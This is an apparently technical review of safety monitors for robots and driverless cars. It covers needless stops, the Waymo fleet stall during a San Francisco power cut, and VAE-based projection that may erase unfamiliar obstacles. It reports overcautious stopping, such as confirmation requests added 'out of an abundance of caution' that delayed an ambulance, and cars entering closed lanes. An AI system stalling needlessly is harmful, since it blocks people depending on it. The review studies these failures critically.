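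Guerin and colleagues also tested the assumption that stopping is safe. In their third example, a drone that has lost its position must choose a place to land, and a monitor can reject unsafe places. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when each candidate place was assessed separately, but about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone finally landed, and it sometimes made the outcome more dangerous. Rejecting a good landing place can leave the drone with no other, in which case it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

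Random stopping is also a useful baseline for other monitors. Dario and colleagues, who tested monitors on runway images, combined their novelty and error monitors with a third that checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's design limits. On images without added disturbances, the three together caught 48% of the network's errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Including correct rejections, they rejected 41%, so rejecting images at random at the same rate would have caught about 41% of the errors. The novelty monitor alone rejected 19% of the images and caught a fifth of the errors, which is no better than chance. The error monitor did about twice as well as chance. Dario and colleagues think current monitors leave availability too low for safety-critical systems.

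### What a stop costs on the street

All these scales measure the harm of a needless stop only by how long the robot stands still. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that such a stop can do other harm. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, where the company Waymo operates driverless taxis.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may cross. Waymo added these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution". The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit lights in one day, so the intersections were generally passable. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

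Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion, so it overstates how often cars waited for an answer at a dark signal. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service.

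Much of the burden fell on other people. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

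Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each request for help may have been reasonable, but the cars all depended on the same group of remote workers. If 829 cars each ran at 90% autonomy, the highest level in the table for the real car, about 83 would need help at any moment. An unfamiliar condition that affects a whole city can push that number much higher, because it makes many cars uncertain at once. McAllister and colleagues' experiments involve one car and a helper who is always available.

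Waymo responded by adding an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark areas without power, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Marking an area makes the condition familiar to the whole fleet, much as Richter and Roy's car becomes familiar with a new hallway, but it works only for conditions that somebody has recognised. UNISafe's stalling in simulation is a similar problem on a smaller scale, though it blocked nobody.

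Stopping less often also has risks, and the same fleet has sometimes not been cautious enough. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports a recall of all 4,488 cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and others did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

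Stopping can cause problems even when the danger is real. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. A measure based only on averted crashes and autonomous time would score those stops the same as stops in an empty hallway.

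## Does the mapping keep an unfamiliar hazard in the picture?

Projection can also fail without stopping the robot. The decoder has learned only from familiar scenes, so it may leave a new obstacle out of the images it produces. If it does, the collision predictor receives images of a clear path and predicts with high confidence that the robot can drive on.

In the earlier invented example, the robot stopped for a new obstacle because its four decoded images led to very different predictions. Suppose instead that all four images show open floor and give predictions of 5.1, 4.9, 5.2 and 4.8 seconds. The mean is 5.0 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.16, so with β at 1 the result is 4.84 seconds and the robot drives into the obstacle. It would stop only if β were above about 19, which would also make it stop in many familiar corridors. An ensemble wouldn't help, because all its networks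 would receive images of open floor.

In this case the robot would have been better off without projection, because a plain predictor receives the obstacle's pixels and might respond to them.

### Where the obstacle could disappear

Projection assumes that the same latent variables describe familiar and unfamiliar scenes, but there may be no latent value for a traffic cone. McAllister and colleagues also expect the encoder to drop features that varied little in training, such as ceiling colour. If no training image contained a cone, the presence of cones didn't vary either, so the encoder could drop the cone too, even though the robot can hit it.

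The researchers train the VAE separately from the predictor, so it learns without any record of collisions. It is trained to reproduce pixels accurately. In an image of 64 by 36 pixels, a cone 8 pixels wide and 12 high covers about 4% of the area. Omitting an object of that size therefore adds little to the VAE's training error, even when such objects appear in the training images.

Later stages can't recover information the encoder has lost. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for filters that use only a latent state and a proposed action. If the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, so if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the filter gets one of them wrong. The same reasoning applies to projection. If the encoder returns the same distribution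 over z with and without the cone, the decoded images and the predictions will also have the same distributions in both cases, whatever the value of β.

A second encoder that receives the original image can recover details the first one dropped, but not details the camera missed. Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with a block in the way. They compared filters based on a classifier added to an existing world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated all three to the same limit on accepting dangerous actions. The filter with the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Projection might benefit from a similar encoder trained on collisions, but its labels would come from familiar obstacles, so it could still miss a new one.

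### Evidence that generative models leave things out

Older experiments show that a mapping can leave out unfamiliar objects. *Training Adversarial Discriminators for Cross-channel Abnormal Event Detection in Crowds* (2017) describes networks trained on ordinary crowd scenes. Abnormal objects were "completely missing from the reconstructions", and the method used their absence to detect them. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), a network trained to translate medical scans into the style of a tumour-free collection removed tumours from the scans. When the collection contained only scans with tumours, the network added tumours to healthy scans.

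A model can omit even things that were in its training data. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found that a generator trained on photographs of churches tended to leave out people, cars and fences rather than blur or distort them. The scenes looked complete without them, so a collision predictor would have no visible trace of them to respond to.

These experiments used generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that resemble the training set. A VAE is trained to produce images that resemble its input, so it may preserve more of that input. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) reports that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of the input whatever it contains, much as image compression does. A cone might then remain visible as a blurred shape. But the VAE that McAllister and colleagues built has only 32 latent variables, which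 leaves little room for details it did not learn to encode.

### A new maze with old walls

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe an error much like the one that threatens projection. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, navigation and arcade games, and kept ten new tasks for testing. In their example, the encoder and decoder reproduce an image of an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from training. They call this perceptual hallucination. It happens before the world model predicts anything, so every later prediction starts from the wrong maze.

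They measured how closely the reconstructed images matched the originals in decibels, where higher is better. The average was 38.3 for ten familiar tasks and 17.3 for the ten new ones, so the squared error was roughly 120 times as large on the new tasks. General-purpose encoders and decoders trained on far larger image collections scored between 32 and 37 on the new tasks, so broader training data seems to prevent much of the problem. But a VAE that could reproduce anything would also reproduce the black ceiling, and the collision predictor would still receive an unfamiliar image. Projection needs a model that changes the ceiling and keeps the cone, which accurate reconstruction alone doesn't provide.

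The "predictable" in the paper's title refers to three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. One decodes the predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the change:

‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

Another signal measures how much the prediction shifts during the later steps of turning noise into a latent state. The third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. All three were higher when the predicted video was worse, with an absolute correlation of about 0.80. They also detected when the model ignored the robot's action and when its predicted video was no better than repeating the last frame, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94.

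Those tests covered only the 200 training tasks and did not measure how well the signals detect perceptual hallucination. However, the re-encoding signal averaged 3.86 on the new tasks and 1.33 on the familiar ones, so it responds to a wholly unfamiliar scene. It could still miss a neatly erased cone. If the decoded image shows an empty floor, encoding it again should give the latent state for an empty floor, and the change will be small.

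To prevent this, Hansen and Wang collected 50 runs of each new task and trained the model further. With all their sources of data combined, reconstruction quality on the new tasks rose to about 38 decibels. They had to retrain the encoder and decoder as well as the part that predicts the next state. When they retrained only the part that predicts the next state, the predicted videos remained much worse than repeating the last frame. Giving every familiar task equal weight in training helped slightly on those tasks but did not improve reconstruction on the new ones.

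This remedy isn't enough by itself for projection. Once the VAE has learned to reproduce the new building accurately, the predictor will receive images of a place it wasn't trained on. It would then also need further training on records of collisions in the new building, which projection was meant to make unnecessary.

### The car that jumps back to safety

Seo and colleagues report a similar error in a world model's predictions. A simulated car had to avoid two forbidden areas, but the training data didn't cover what happens when it enters one of them. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would suddenly reappear in a safe place.

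They then compared ways to detect such predictions, using 1,000 training runs that never entered the forbidden area. Each method's score determined which predictions the filter treated as failures. The table shows how well the resulting filters classified states and how often their fallback policies kept the car safe.

| Score | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | Runs that stayed safe |
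|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted latent state | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| Density of the latent state and action together | 87% | 98% | 77% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The first column is the true negative rate, meaning the share of unsafe states correctly identified, because the paper counts safe states as positives. Using the density of the latent state alone missed 44% of the unsafe states, probably because the car's imagined position after the jump was ordinary. Including the action helped because steering out of bounds from the edge of the permitted area was rare in training, even if the predicted result looked normal.

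The action may not be essential. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, scored each predicted latent state by how plausibly it followed from the previous one. Without using the action, their method separated accurate from inaccurate predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in one simulated environment and 0.69 in another. A simple density score that ignored the previous state reached 0.65 and 0.63. Adding the action in the first environment left the result at 0.80. Most of the improvement over the density score seems to come from the comparison with the previous state, although this experiment measured accuracy rather than safety.

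For projection, a check has to compare the decoded images with the original image. Checking whether the decoded images look familiar is useless, since the method is designed to make them familiar. The analogy between world models and projection is limited, because a world model predicts the future without a camera image to correct it, whereas the encoder in projection receives an image that contains the cone. The jumping car shows that a learned model can replace a dangerous scene with a safe one, but not how often a VAE would do this to a cone in plain view. Adding the action wouldn't help, because in projection the image is the unfamiliar part.

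Alrasheed and colleagues also point out a limit of their method, which assumes that a wrong prediction lies outside the set of realistic states. If the error leads to another realistic state, no correction method can distinguish it from the truth. Erasing an obstacle from a corridor is this kind of error, because empty corridors are common.

### Broader distributions and better inference

McAllister and colleagues reply that a completely unfamiliar input should produce a broad distribution over images, which should make the robot cautious. In their simulation, the car's uncertainty was higher when a cone was in view.

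The VAE's encoder learns how wide to make its distribution from familiar images only, so nothing in its training teaches it to return a broad distribution for an unfamiliar one. If an image has no recognisable content, the encoder might fall back on the broad reference distribution p(z). A cone in an otherwise ordinary corridor is a harder case, because the encoder might recognise the corridor and return a narrow distribution centred on latent values for an empty corridor. Unfamiliar images rarely received latent values unused in training, which suggests that the decoded images will look realistic, but a realistic image can still omit the cone.

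They also suggest replacing the encoder with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which would search for values of z that explain the image. If the encoder is at fault and the decoder can produce something similar to the cone, the search might find a familiar box that matches the cone's position and size better than an empty floor does. But the search must measure how well each z explains the unfamiliar image, and the only decoder available produces images with white ceilings. A mismatch over the whole ceiling could easily outweigh a mismatch over a small cone.

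The search also can't find an object that the decoder can't draw. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes how the researchers who studied the church generator looked for the internal values that would best reproduce a given photograph. They searched an intermediate layer of the network, which gave them more freedom than searching the original latent variables, but some kinds of object were still missing from the reproductions.

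Another option is to use the erasure as a signal. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) presents a system that fills patches of road with the surrounding road texture, which tends to remove any obstacle there. A network then compares the result with the original image and marks the obstacles. It learns which differences matter, because simply subtracting the images would raise false alarms about road markings and changes in texture. The system detected real obstacles of kinds absent from its training data.

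A black ceiling would create a large overall difference between the original and decoded images, but a robot could avoid that problem by comparing only the floor along its planned path. It could combine this check with projection, although new carpets and reflections might still cause false alarms.

### Does attention reveal what matters?

Chen and colleagues decide what is relevant in another way. Their novelty detector uses maps of the pixels that most influenced a steering network. To make the maps, they combined the responses of the network's deeper layers, which represent more relevant features, with those of its earlier layers, which record location more precisely.

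The maps depend on what the network has learned. The map from a network trained on random steering angles was not meaningful, but the map from one trained on real angles highlighted features such as the edge of the road. If the training roads never contained cones, though, the network may not have learned to respond to them. The edges of the road would still be visible, so the map might look normal and the detector might miss a cone in the middle of the road, as projection can.

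Their experiments don't settle the question. The new images came from an entirely different driving environment or from familiar roads with random noise added. None showed a familiar road with a new obstacle. The noisy images were harder to separate from normal ones because some key features, such as lane markings, still appeared in the maps. This suggests that a single cone on a familiar road could be even harder to detect. The researchers also say they don't try to determine whether the steering output is correct.

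Other studies of such maps have mixed results. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a steering network's errors, which it predicted better from these maps than from camera images, so the maps contain useful information about mistakes. But *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) shows cases in which a driving model appeared to give too little attention to important cues, such as those for looking both ways before a right turn. The model may not have learned the right behaviour, or the attention map may have failed to explain it.

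Monitoring observed prediction errors, as Cao and Bansal do, also fails if the encoder leaves the obstacle out.

Adding a different kind of sensor is a more direct remedy. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the safety filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time. This failure differs from an image encoder leaving out a visible cone, because temperature is hard to see in a colour image. But a distance sensor could also detect a cone that the image encoder leaves out, provided its readings reach the decision without passing through the same encoder.

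Kim and colleagues also tested how much safety information the encoded observations contained by training a simple classifier on them to tell safe moments from unsafe ones. With colour images, the classifier was right 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 63% because most moments were safe and it did much worse on the unsafe ones. Engineers could use the same method to check whether a VAE's latent variables still show that an obstacle is present.

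### What a fair test would need

McAllister and colleagues say that projection has no formal guarantee and that its decisions must be tested in practice. They know of no other method that offers a guarantee for neural networks and camera images. This makes the tests important, and theirs examined new textures and new obstacles in separate experiments.

A total across all objects, like the one in the cone experiment, can hide erasure. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded crashes are with walls and 10 are with cones. One method averts 88 of the wall crashes and none of the cone crashes, for a total of 88%. Another averts 78 wall crashes and 8 cone crashes, for a total of 86%. The first method scores slightly higher despite averting no cone crashes.

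A fairer test would mix harmless changes and new hazards in the same trial, so a robot couldn't do well by always stopping for anything new or always ignoring it. The test could use four versions of each scene, with the robot in the same position and planning the same actions in each.

| Scene | Correct response | Likely cause of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ceiling, clear path | Drive on | General overcaution |
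| Black ceiling, clear path | Drive on | Treating harmless novelty as danger |
| Usual ceiling, cone on the path | Stop | Erasing or ignoring the hazard |
| Black ceiling, cone on the path | Stop | The same, possibly made worse by the new ceiling |

The researchers would report the share of cone crashes averted separately from the share of clear paths on which the robot stopped. They would choose β beforehand from familiar scenes, since nobody can tune it on hazards that have yet to appear. They would run each predictor on the same images with and without projection to see whether projection ever turns a correct stop into a crash. They could also count how many of the 100 decoded images for each scene contain something solid where the cone stands. This would show whether the VAE erased the cone or the predictor was wrong even with the cone in its input.

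The obstacles would need to vary in size, distance and similarity to familiar objects, because a cone that resembles a training object is an easy case. The number of obstacles matters too. If a robot stopped for all 30 new obstacles in a test, its true rate of missing such obstacles could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
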